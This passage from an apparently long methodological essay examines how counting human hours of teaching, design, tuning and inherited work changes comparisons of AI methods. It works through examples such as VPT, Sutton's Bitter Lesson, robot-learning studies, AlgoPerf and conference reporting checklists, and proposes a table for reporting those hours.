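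Human work that is freely available today can also become restricted. Kandpal and Raffel note that a growing number of websites block the programs that collect text for large developers, and that some publishers now charge for a licence. A newcomer may therefore have to pay for text that a team with an existing copy can still treat as free.

The defence is also weaker when the new task differs greatly from the old data, because the team then has to supply more of the human work itself. Even within Minecraft, VPT needed new recordings of people playing to learn some skills. Further training on about 3,000 hours of web video from the early part of the game made it produce crafting tables 2.5 times as often. Training instead on recordings of contractors building houses raised the rate 213-fold, and VPT made wooden and stone tools for the first time. Those recordings cost $8,000, which paid for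 about 400 hours of work.

Baker and colleagues say their approach should work in any field with plenty of free video, such as ordinary computer use, though they tested it only on Minecraft. A hospital that wants to automate its own booking software has no such videos. It could still download a general model that recognises buttons and menus, and count no human effort for it. But its staff would have to record themselves using the software, and all the hours they spend on this belong in the count.

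## When counting human effort changes which method appears to scale

A model trained on the hospital's recordings would learn to use one piece of software. If the hospital bought another, its staff would have to record themselves again. People could disagree about whether such a method "scales", partly because the word has at least three meanings.

A method can scale by producing better results with more computing. AlphaGo Zero did this because it could play more games against itself without extra teaching. A method can also scale by improving as people put in more hours, for example recording demonstrations, or by needing little human work for each new task.

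A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A program that copies demonstrations usually improves with more of them, but it may need as many for its tenth task as it did for its first. The KAIROS waterfall script used little computing power and wouldn't have improved with more.

### When a general learner becomes cheaper than scripts

The hours for methods A and B, the two methods that both scored 80%, followed a simple formula. With F hours of one-off effort and m hours of per-task effort, the total for N tasks is

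$$H(N) = F + mN$$

Suppose a general learner takes 200 hours to build and 5 hours per task, while a scripted system takes 10 hours to set up and 25 hours per task. Both do the tasks equally well.

| Tasks | General learner | Scripts | Less human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 hours | 35 hours | Scripts |
| 4 | 220 hours | 110 hours | Scripts |
| 10 | 250 hours | 260 hours | Learner |
| 20 | 300 hours | 510 hours | Learner |
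| 100 | 700 hours | 2,510 hours | Learner |

The two lines cross at (200 − 10) / (25 − 5) = 9.5 tasks, so the learner takes less total human effort from the tenth task on.

Many benchmarks have fewer tasks than that, including BASALT with four and MineRL Diamond with one. If each team had 110 hours in a four-task contest, a team writing scripts could finish all four, while a team building the learner would be just over halfway through its one-off work and have nothing to enter. The results would favour scripts, which are the right choice for four tasks but not for forty. A benchmark that reports only scores can mislead in the other direction, because someone with three tasks might choose the learner for its generality and spend 130 extra hours on it.

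The crossing point depends heavily on the effort per task. If retuning the learner for every task raises that effort from 5 hours to 15, the learner takes less total effort only from the 20th task onward. At 25 hours per task, it never does. An error of 10 hours in the one-off effort moves the crossing point by only half a task. The total for a single task isn't enough to separate the two kinds of effort, so a benchmark needs at least two tasks, with hours reported for each, before anyone can estimate m.

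The formula also assumes that m stays constant. If people reuse parts of old scripts and each script takes 10% less time than the last, the scripts never take more than 260 hours in total, and the learner always takes more. If the learner's per-task effort falls at the same rate, its total is lower from the 29th task on. A steady 10% reduction is generous, but the example shows that a small amount of reuse can matter more than the initial gap.

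### Sutton's argument for general methods

The best-known argument about scaling is about computing. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and argues that methods which make use of more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and the essay has had a large influence on how people think about AI progress. The argument has four premises:

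| Premise | Evidence it needs | Does that include human effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing keeps getting much cheaper | Prices over time | No |
| Building in knowledge helps in the short term | Results with and without the knowledge, for the same working time | Yes |
| Hand-built methods stop improving, while search and learning keep improving with more computing | Results at several levels of computing, with human work held constant | Yes |
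| Time spent on hand-built knowledge is time lost to general methods | How researchers spend their hours, and what the hours produce | Yes |

If all four are true, researchers who build knowledge into their systems will tend to lose in the long run. Sutton supports this with the history of four fields. In chess and Go, programs that used search, and later learning, beat programs based on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton doesn't report how many hours people worked in any of these fields.

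Chess shows why it matters to count the hours people put in. Sutton credits the 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, to massive search. But the winning program, Deep Blue, also judged positions using about 8,000 features, most of them tuned by hand. The version that played Kasparov the year before had about 6,400. IBM's team improved both the search and the hand-built knowledge between the two matches, so we can't tell from the result alone how much each contributed. Go is a cleaner case because AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play.

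In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that general methods move human work elsewhere. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Some networks also misread a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign, partly because they haven't learned that stop signs are red. People could supply that knowledge by building in a way to recognise colours under different lighting, or by collecting a huge training set and putting the knowledge into its labels. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to count only the built-in method as human work, and wants comparisons to use the total cost.

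Brooks is right about what to count, but moving work can still reduce the total effort. People designed the pattern-recognising layers once and have reused them for many image tasks, whereas they have to label examples for each new set of categories. Brooks gives no hours either, so the exchange doesn't show whether the total fell.

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, accepts that general methods will win eventually, but disputes that time spent on hand-built methods is wasted. Conventional engineering can get a robot working sooner, and a working robot collects data for learning. Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years (193,000 hours) of robot data. People help when a machine drops a package, which happens a few times an hour. If they step in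 three times an hour for one minute each, the data took about 9,600 hours of human help, compared with 193,000 hours if people had steered the robots by hand.

Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has an interest in this example, and package sorting provides much less variety than a general-purpose robot needs. Still, the example shows that hand-built code can increase the data available for learning.

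Large language models are a harder case for the argument. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel asked whether they fit the lesson, and Sutton said they use massive computing but also put in a lot of human knowledge. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and would count that as another instance of the lesson. Patel asked why such systems couldn't start from a language model. Sutton agreed that this isn't bad in principle, but said that in practice people have always got locked into the human-knowledge approach.

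This makes the lesson hard to test. People can credit computing if language models keep winning, and blame the human knowledge in the training text if they lose. Anyone making a fair prediction would have to state in advance whether inherited human work counts as built-in knowledge.

According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, most of the wider debate consists of assertions and isolated demonstrations. A direct test would be to give both approaches the same number of human hours, increase the computing power, and see which improves more.

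### Comparing methods by the time labellers spent

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) came close to this kind of test for human hours in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries until only one was left.

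Labellers either wrote summaries for the model to imitate or chose the better of two summaries the model had written. Wu and colleagues compared pure imitation with a method that starts with imitation and then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on those choices. To save labellers' time, they ran this comparison on passages from early in the books instead of on whole books.

Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and writing a summary took 4, so a demonstration took 6.5 minutes. A comparison took 1.8 minutes on average, because labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage and read the passage only once. The hours below are based on these timings.

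| Method | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Total labels | Labellers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 1,083 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 692 hours |
| Imitation | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 2,167 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,383 hours |

With 10,000 labels, reinforcement learning did about as well as the other method but took 36% less human time. With 20,000 labels, it did clearly better and still took 36% less time. Wu and colleagues report that its advantage was therefore larger when they plotted results by hours instead of labels.

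Much of the saving comes from grouping the comparisons, so that a labeller reads a passage once for several of them. If labellers read a passage for only one comparison, each comparison would take 4 minutes and the saving would fall from 36% to 19%. Grouping also loses some information. Three summaries have six possible orders, so comparing them with each other gives 2.58 bits, while three separate comparisons give 3. The measured results already include this loss, since the researchers trained on the grouped comparisons.

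The totals leave out the work of building and tuning the reinforcement learning system. At the smaller size, the system saved 392 hours of labelling. A team that needed 500 hours to get it working would lose time on its first project and gain time on a similar second one. Wu and colleagues adapted a procedure from earlier work on summarising, so part of the building and tuning had already been done. The table also leaves out the hidden supervision labellers provided by judging imitation models at several settings.

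Splitting the books into smaller tasks saved far more labeller time than reinforcement learning did. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks. In the time labellers spent producing 100,000 labels, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

The rule for splitting the books was hand-written, and it also limits the system. The model misread a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand, because only the wider chapter shows that the request is for a dance, not marriage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that splitting tasks could be a fundamental limitation. This fits Sutton's account, in which built-in knowledge helps early and hinders later. However, the study doesn't show that a system without the split would have done better for the same amount of human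 time.

### Manual work that a count of demonstrations misses

A study can give every method the same number of demonstrations and still hide differences in how much human effort each method needs per task. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of teaching a robot from videos of people. For each of four tasks, such as putting a mug on a plate, every method gets the same 40 or 100 robot demonstrations and up to 100 or 300 human videos.

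The methods also need different amounts of manual preparation. Point Policy represents a scene by a few *keypoints*, such as points on the mug, which someone has to mark on one image for each new task. Xiao and colleagues note that this effort grows in proportion to the number of tasks. GHOST uses the distance between thumb and finger to detect when a person grasps something, and someone has to choose the threshold for each task.

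| Method | Average success on the four tasks | Manual preparation for each new task |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 58.1% | Choose a grasp threshold |
| Point Policy | 32.5% | Mark keypoints on one image |
| AMPLIFY | 30.6% | Minimal |
| Phantom | 25.9% | Minimal |

The two methods with the most manual preparation came first and second, although Point Policy's lead over AMPLIFY is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

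However, keypoints alone don't stop Point Policy from scaling to many tasks. All four methods need new demonstrations for every task, so the human effort they require would grow with the number of tasks even without keypoints. Xiao and colleagues give no timings, but if a human video takes 10 seconds to record and a robot demonstration takes 30, then 300 videos and 100 robot demonstrations take 100 minutes, and five minutes of marking keypoints adds only 5%. (In the simulated tests, the robot demonstrations took no human time because a program generated them.) The keypoints would matter much more if a later version needed only a few demonstrations.

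More videos also didn't reliably improve results. They helped the robot put the mug on a plate, but often made it worse at fitting a ring over a peg. A method can therefore scale with human hours on an easy task but not on one that needs precision. The benchmark has only four tasks, too few to show which result is more typical.

### Robot studies that report hours

Robot researchers often plot results against the amount of data. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that average scores rose from 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations to 0.58 with a million, but a demonstration could last five seconds or five minutes. Studies that report hours are easier to interpret, though the hours usually measure recording length, not the time people worked.

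Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, trained a two-armed robot to fold clothes. Its success rate was 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% with 120 hours and 82% with 160. These hours don't include the time spent writing a standard procedure for each part of the task or checking the recordings by hand. The 160 hours consist of 8,000 demonstrations averaging 72 seconds each. If arranging the clothes and reviewing the recording took another 36 seconds per demonstration, the total would be 240 hours.

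The finding that extra demonstrations stopped helping still holds after this correction. Work repeated for each demonstration stretches the whole time axis by the same factor, so the curve still flattens at three-quarters of the largest amount tested. However, the time needed to reach 84% rises from 120 hours to 180.

Xu and colleagues also had operators correct the robot when it failed, and three rounds of corrections raised success from 58% to 93%. This shows that corrections can improve a robot beyond the plateau reached with demonstrations alone. It doesn't show that an hour of corrections is more useful than an hour of demonstrations, because the paper doesn't report how many hours the corrections took. The robot that started at 58% had also learned from a different set of demonstrations, covering ten parts of household tasks. A full count of human effort would include the time operators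 spent waiting for failures and the trials used to decide which parts of the tasks needed the most corrections.

Other researchers use recordings of people's hands, which don't require a robot. In *Traj2Action* (2025), replacing some robot demonstrations with human ones gave the same 60% success rate with 20% less collection time. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used far more human video, filmed by people wearing cameras in homes, shops and workshops. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and found that the error in predicting hand movements followed

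$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

where D is the amount of video in thousands of hours. (The paper says hours, but then the error would be negative above about 3,000 hours.) Each doubling of the video lowers the error by about 0.002. On real robot tasks, the average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

The conclusion that more video helps still holds under a fuller count of human effort, because every model then learned each task from the same number of robot demonstrations, usually 100. The amount of human effort behind the video is much less certain. It may be small, as with the Minecraft videos. But if someone paid people to perform the activities, those people could have spent the additional 19,000 hours recording over a million one-minute robot demonstrations instead. Zheng and colleagues didn't test which would have helped more.

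They also report "one-shot" learning, with 88% success at folding a shirt after a single robot demonstration, but the robot also learned from 100 human demonstrations of the same task. This shows that human demonstrations can replace most of the robot ones, but a team should still plan for 101 demonstrations in total.

### Engineering that grows along with the data

Performance can also seem to improve faster with data than it does if engineers improve the system while the dataset grows. Suppose a robot succeeds 50% of the time with 100 hours of data, and each tenfold increase in data adds 10 points. With 1,000 hours it should reach 60%, but engineering improvements worth another 8 points bring it to 68%. Someone who looks only at the amount of data will conclude that each tenfold increase adds 18 points and expect 86% with 10,000 hours, but without further engineering the robot will reach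 78%.

For example, the robotics company Generalist announced a model called GEN-1 in April 2026 that averaged 99% success on tasks where its previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64%. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of training data for the earlier model, and GEN-1 used over 500,000. But the company also used more computing power, changed the training methods and how the model runs, and spent months on engineering, so the 35-point gain doesn't show how much the extra data helped. Comparing GEN-0 with a version that had no pretraining is more informative. That version averaged 19%, so most of GEN-0's 64% came from pretraining.

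GEN-1 also shows how large one-off effort can become. The half-million hours are 57 years of recordings, mostly or entirely from devices worn by people. Each new task then needs about one hour of robot data. Suppose a task would otherwise need 120 hours of demonstrations, as clothes folding did for Xu and colleagues. Each task would then save 119 hours, so the hours saved would match the hours recorded after 500,000 / 119, or about 4,200 tasks. This estimate is rough because the two projects used different robots and reached different success rates, and some of the recordings may have taken little extra time.

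The figure of one hour per task also leaves out the human guidance and practice on the robot that Generalist uses to improve its results. If these and the engineers' time bring the total to 20 hours per task, the recordings save as many hours as they took to make after 5,000 tasks instead of 4,200. That makes little difference to the company's decision to collect the data, but a customer who is given the model and plans one hour for a new task would need 19 more.

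## What papers and competitions can report and enforce

Customers could plan for extra hours like those if companies published them. Conferences are well placed to ask for such figures, because researchers already have to fill in a checklist about their methods when they submit a paper.

### What conferences ask authors

NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without its checklist. Three of the 16 questions concern effort, but none of the 16 covers how long anyone worked. The three cover how the authors chose their settings, how much computing each experiment took, and what instructions and pay any crowdworkers received. Authors should also disclose whether the whole project took more computing than the published experiments, for example because some runs failed.

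Authors often need to know how many hours people worked anyway. NeurIPS (2026) requires them to pay crowd and contract workers at least the local minimum hourly rate. A team that pays per label can't tell whether it complies without estimating how long each label takes.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences on language processing, asks authors to report what they paid for each task and how they estimated the time it would take. A reader who also knows the number of tasks can then calculate the teaching hours. It also asks authors to describe tuning by hand, including attempts that didn't help, and to name the dataset they tuned on, which reveals some hidden supervision. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from an earlier conference in the same field, asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

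Neither of the two current checklists covers designer effort. Authors are asked to report the computing that a failed experiment used, but not how long somebody worked on it. ACL Rolling Review tells authors who don't know their exact computing total that "an estimate is better than nothing", and the same advice would work for hours of designer effort.

Adding a question may not produce many answers, though. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers from these conferences reported about 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers gave the number of annotated items for 86% of tasks, but described the annotators' training for only 19%. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but it didn't jump when the conferences introduced their checklist in 2022, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

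The survey can't show how often authors report hours, because time isn't among the 21 items it scores. An older survey of a different field, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), found that only 55% of papers with original human annotation gave even the number of annotators.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues do report their own hours, but the total is ambiguous. Twelve people checked a sample of papers by hand. Two were professors, who together spent about ten hours. The other ten were postdocs, PhD students and master's students, who according to the paper "each contributed approximately 50 hours". The total is 160 hours if "each" refers to the three groups, and about 510 if it refers to the ten people. The paper puts the cost at €6,300, which is €39 an hour for 160 hours or €12 an hour for 510. Since €12 is too little for university researchers, 160 hours is probably right, but readers shouldn't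 have to infer this from the cost.

### Nineteen minutes per hint

*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a much clearer account. The researchers taught an AI agent to do office tasks with email, calendars and spreadsheets. A person reads a failed attempt, describes the mistake and writes a hint that would have prevented it. A language model finds other places where the agent made the same mistake, and the agent tries those steps again with the hint. The agent then learns, through training, to act the same way without the hint.

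| Step | Minutes per finished hint |
|---|---|
| Read a failed attempt and identify the mistake | 5 |
| Write the description used to find similar mistakes | 2 |
| Check what it finds | 3 |
| Revise the description and check again (half the time) | 2 |
| Write the hint | 2 |
| Check the corrected steps | 3 |
| Revise the hint and check again (half the time) | 2 |
| Total | 19 |

The 24 hints for the office tasks took 19 minutes each, or 7.6 hours in total. The 32 hints for a second benchmark, which tests looking up information, took 10.1 hours.

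Unlike a total, the breakdown shows that writing takes only 5 of the 19 minutes and that people spend the rest reading and checking, so a faster way to write hints would save little. Readers can also test the assumption about revisions. The office total would be 6 hours if no hint needed revising, and 9.2 hours if every description and hint needed one revision. The two totals are swapped elsewhere in the paper, and readers can tell which version is correct by multiplying 19 minutes by the number of hints.

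However, the 7.6 hours exclude what may be most of the human work. Before the corrections began, the researchers had written a first set of hints with general advice and examples for each type of task. The underlying model completed 14.6% of the office tasks when it had descriptions of its tools but none of this advice. The agent completed 82.8% after a first round of training on the untimed hints, and 90.3% after the two rounds of timed hints. The published hours therefore cover the work behind the last 7.5 percentage points. If writing the first hints took a 40-hour week, the total would be more than six times the published figure.

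The comparison with other models has the same gap. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, completed 89.9% of the office tasks with the researchers' advice in its prompt. Alakuijala and colleagues adjusted that prompt by inspecting failures and adding hints until the results stopped improving. They don't say how long this took, so readers can't tell which of the two nearly equal systems needed more human work.

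The timings are also estimates for AI researchers who already knew the tasks and never had to wait for the model. The benchmark came with correct answers, so failed attempts could be identified automatically. A company without such answers would have to find some of the failures by hand.

### Capping total hours

When papers report how much human effort each method used, readers still have to adjust for the differences. A competition can try to prevent those differences, for example by giving every team the same number of hours to divide between labels, rules and tuning. The results then measure which approach makes the best use of that time.

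If each team had 40 hours, a team using method A from the earlier example could collect four times as many labels as before. A team using method B, which took 42 hours, would have to cut two hours of work. The result could differ from that of a comparison in which both methods reach 80%.

None of the contests described so far worked this way. BASALT capped live feedback but not engineering, and the timed trial of rule writing assigned each person to one job instead of letting people choose.

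The obvious way to get around a cap on human effort is to write scripts before the clock starts and call them a general-purpose library. Organisers could try to prevent this by announcing the task only at the start and having everyone work in one room, but that suits a weekend contest better than a three-month project. They would also have to limit AI agents, which can keep working while the team sleeps.

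### AlgoPerf and equal tuning

Tuning is easier to control than hours if a computer does it. AlgoPerf is a competition for training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a neural network as it learns. Each entry has to train several networks, for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on the same hardware. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the rules, requires any adjustment to a particular task to be an automated part of the algorithm. No one teaches the networks during the contest, but the rules could be adapted to methods that learn from people.

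The first contest had two tracks. In one, teams submitted a range of settings, and the organisers tried five combinations on each task and counted the fastest. They repeated this five times and took the median. In the other track, an entry had to work with fixed settings or do its own tuning during the timed run.

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report results for 18 entries from 10 teams. The winner of the external tuning track was about 28% faster than the organisers' baseline for that track. Only one entry in the self-tuning track beat that track's baseline, by about 8%. The organisers also scored this entry under the external tuning rules, where it would have come eighth. Having separate tracks allows this comparison, which gives a rough idea of how much an entry loses without tuning for each task.

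The organisers ran all the training themselves, which works like a retraining check and makes it hard to exceed the five trials. However, scoring took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, or roughly 3,500 hours per entry in the track with external tuning.

A team can still tune as much as it likes before submitting. The rules let each team submit exactly five combinations, and a team may spend months choosing them. Giving every team the same number of trials during scoring therefore doesn't mean their designers put in the same effort.

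Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that, in a later round, an entry called AdEMAMix came second of 13 in the self-tuning track. AdEMAMix extends AdamW, a standard algorithm, with a longer memory of past steps, which this entry phased in over 500,000 steps. The tasks had planned lengths of only 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the longer memory had little effect and the entry was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW. A version that used the longer memory properly came twelfth. Someone who saw only the ranking would credit a new algorithm with the results of careful tuning.

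### Plotting results against tuning effort

Any fixed number of trials is somewhat arbitrary, and a different number might produce a different winner. Researchers can avoid choosing one by showing how good a result to expect after 1, 5 or 100 trials. Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed this in *Show Your Work* (2019), which ACL Rolling Review names as a source for its checklist. If n trials gave the scores v₁ to vₙ, from worst to best, the expected best of k random trials is

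$$E_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

The bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the best of k draws, when the same trial can come up more than once. With scores of 60, 70 and 80, the expected best is 70 for one trial and 74.4 for two. Researchers can draw this curve from a record of every trial they made, without extra runs.

In the 2026 round of AlgoPerf, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four algorithms on all nine tasks. The scores below are the time allowed divided by the time an algorithm needed, averaged over the tasks, so higher is faster. (Some of the times are projections for runs that stopped before reaching the target.)

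| Settings | DiLoCo | NAdamW | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 100 combinations | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Best single combination for all nine tasks | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Best combination for each task | 1.28 | 1.51 | 1.97 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo is the best choice for someone who can run about five trials or fewer, because only 1% of its combinations did badly, compared with at least 70% for the others. For someone who can run 100 trials on every task, Muon is the best choice and DiLoCo is the worst. A comparison at only one number of trials would have missed one of these results.

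The curve counts trials, which can take very different amounts of human time. If a person spends five minutes setting up and reading each one, 100 trials take more than eight hours of that person's time, while an automatic search takes almost none. The curve also depends on the range of settings searched. A researcher who first narrows the range by hand, without reporting that work, will seem to need very few trials.

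The horizontal axis can show teaching effort instead. Xiao and colleagues compared ways of teaching robots from videos and plotted one curve per method against the number of human videos. But they used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, and nothing shows that those settings were tuned equally.

### New tasks after the code is frozen

A competition can also reveal its tasks only after teams have submitted their code. Teams then can't write rules for a particular task or tune on it, so the result measures how well a method handles tasks its designers didn't prepare for. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 work this way, and the disguised interface in MineRL Diamond had a similar purpose.

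AlgoPerf used a milder version in its first round. The organisers also tested entries on held-out variants of the known tasks, with small changes to the networks. An entry that trained a variant too slowly lost its result on the original task. In the track with external tuning, this rule cancelled seven results, including one from the organisers' own baseline. Five of the seven were on the task of predicting properties of molecules. Even so, Kasimbeg and colleagues found the best entries surprisingly robust to the changes.

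Teams can get round this design by guessing. If organisers announce that the hidden tasks will take place in a kitchen, a team can write scripts for 20 likely kitchen tasks, and its score will partly reflect how well it guessed. The hours spent before the freeze also remain uncounted.

Methods that learn from people also need someone to teach them each new task. The organisers could supply the teachers and time them, as BASALT planned to do with live feedback when it retrained entries. They could then measure the teaching effort for each of several tasks themselves, without relying on anyone's records. This is probably the best test of whether a method needs little human work for a new task. It would also be expensive, and an interface that is awkward for strangers would count against a method even if its developers could use it quickly.

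### Assigning developers at random

All these designs compare teams as well as methods, since a strong team can make a weak method look good. Organisers could separate the two by recruiting developers, assigning each one to a method at random and giving them all the same hours.

The main problem is the number of people needed. If developers' scores have a standard deviation of σ and the methods truly differ by δ, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold takes about

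$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

developers per method. In the Snorkel workshop, 14 people using the same tool scored between 12.0 and 48.7, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would then take 19 developers per method, and a 5-point difference would take 77. If each developer worked for 40 hours, even the smaller trial would need 1,520 hours.

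Researchers can reduce these numbers by having each developer use both methods, each on a different task, in random order. Much of the variation in skill then cancels out, although developers learn things from the first task that help with the second.

Earlier studies had some of these features. The rule-writing trial had 24 participants and the study of *DALL* had three groups of nine, but both dealt with jobs that take hours, not months. Even with random assignment, organisers who invented one of the methods may bias the results by teaching it better or recruiting people whose background suits it.

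### A table for reporting

A paper with one team and one method can't use most of these designs, but it can report its human hours in a short table. The table below covers the imitation baseline that the BASALT organisers built in 2022 on VPT, the pretrained Minecraft model. The figures for teaching and judging come from Milani and colleagues.

| Work | Hours | Skill level | One-off or per-task | Measured or estimated |
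|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 361 (all demonstrations supplied) | Paid players with Minecraft experience | Per-task, 85 to 97 each | Measured, as recording length |
| Designing | | | | |
| Tuning | | | | |
| Inherited work | 1,962 of paid play, at least 8,600 of research, 70,000 of play in web videos | Paid players, researchers, the public | One-off | Paid play measured, the rest estimated |
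| Judging | 16 (an equal share of 273 for 17 players) | Online workers | Per-task | Probably measured |

A blank means that nobody has published the figure, so authors who did no tuning should write zero.

The blanks in the table are a serious gap. GoUp, which won that year, used scripts and hand-labelled images, so it differed from the baseline mostly in designing and teaching. Without the designing hours for both, the table can't show how much extra work GoUp's higher score took.

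The last column matters because the figures differ much in quality. The 361 hours exclude setup time, and the 8,600 hours are only a lower bound. Adding the two would give a total that looks more exact than it is.

### Objections to counting hours

People report their own hours, and they may misremember them or have a reason to understate them. A sensitivity check shows whether honest mistakes could change the ranking. If two methods took 10 and 42 hours, both figures could be wrong by half without changing the order. If they took 10 and 12, a 20% error in one of them could change it. Authors can also give a range, which is especially useful for work with AI agents, where estimates for the same messages ran from 6.8 to 60 hours. But a range doesn't protect against deliberate understatement. When prize money depends on the hours, organisers should rely only on what they can time themselves.

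Developers may differ more than methods do, and the Snorkel scores support this concern. Adding a column for skill level helps only a little, because two people with the same job title can work at very different speeds. When each method has a single developer, a sensitivity check can show how much faster one developer would have to be to explain the result, but not whether they were that much faster. Most papers can't resolve this problem, because doing so requires trials with several developers per method.

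Research time is also hard to divide among projects. Authors can apply the three charging rules for inherited work and report the range. Suppose a team spent 400 hours on a software library, has used it in four projects, and needed 20 more hours for its latest method. The method is charged 20, 120 or 420 hours, depending on whether the rule counts none, a quarter or all of the library time. A rival that took 60 hours without the library required less effort under two of the rules, so readers have to choose the rule that fits their situation. If the rival had taken 500 hours, the team's method would have required less effort under all three.

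The last objection, that more reporting would burden small teams, is true of the stricter designs, since few groups could pay for AlgoPerf's computing or recruit 38 developers. But a team can fill in the table from memory in perhaps an hour, and can improve the teaching row by timing ten examples, as Yue and colleagues did for their memory annotations. Months of design work are harder to reconstruct at the end of a project, so it helps to keep rough weekly notes, which a team is more likely to keep up than an exact log. Conferences could reduce the burden further by requiring the table only from authors who claim that their method saves human effort, because they need those hours to support the claim.
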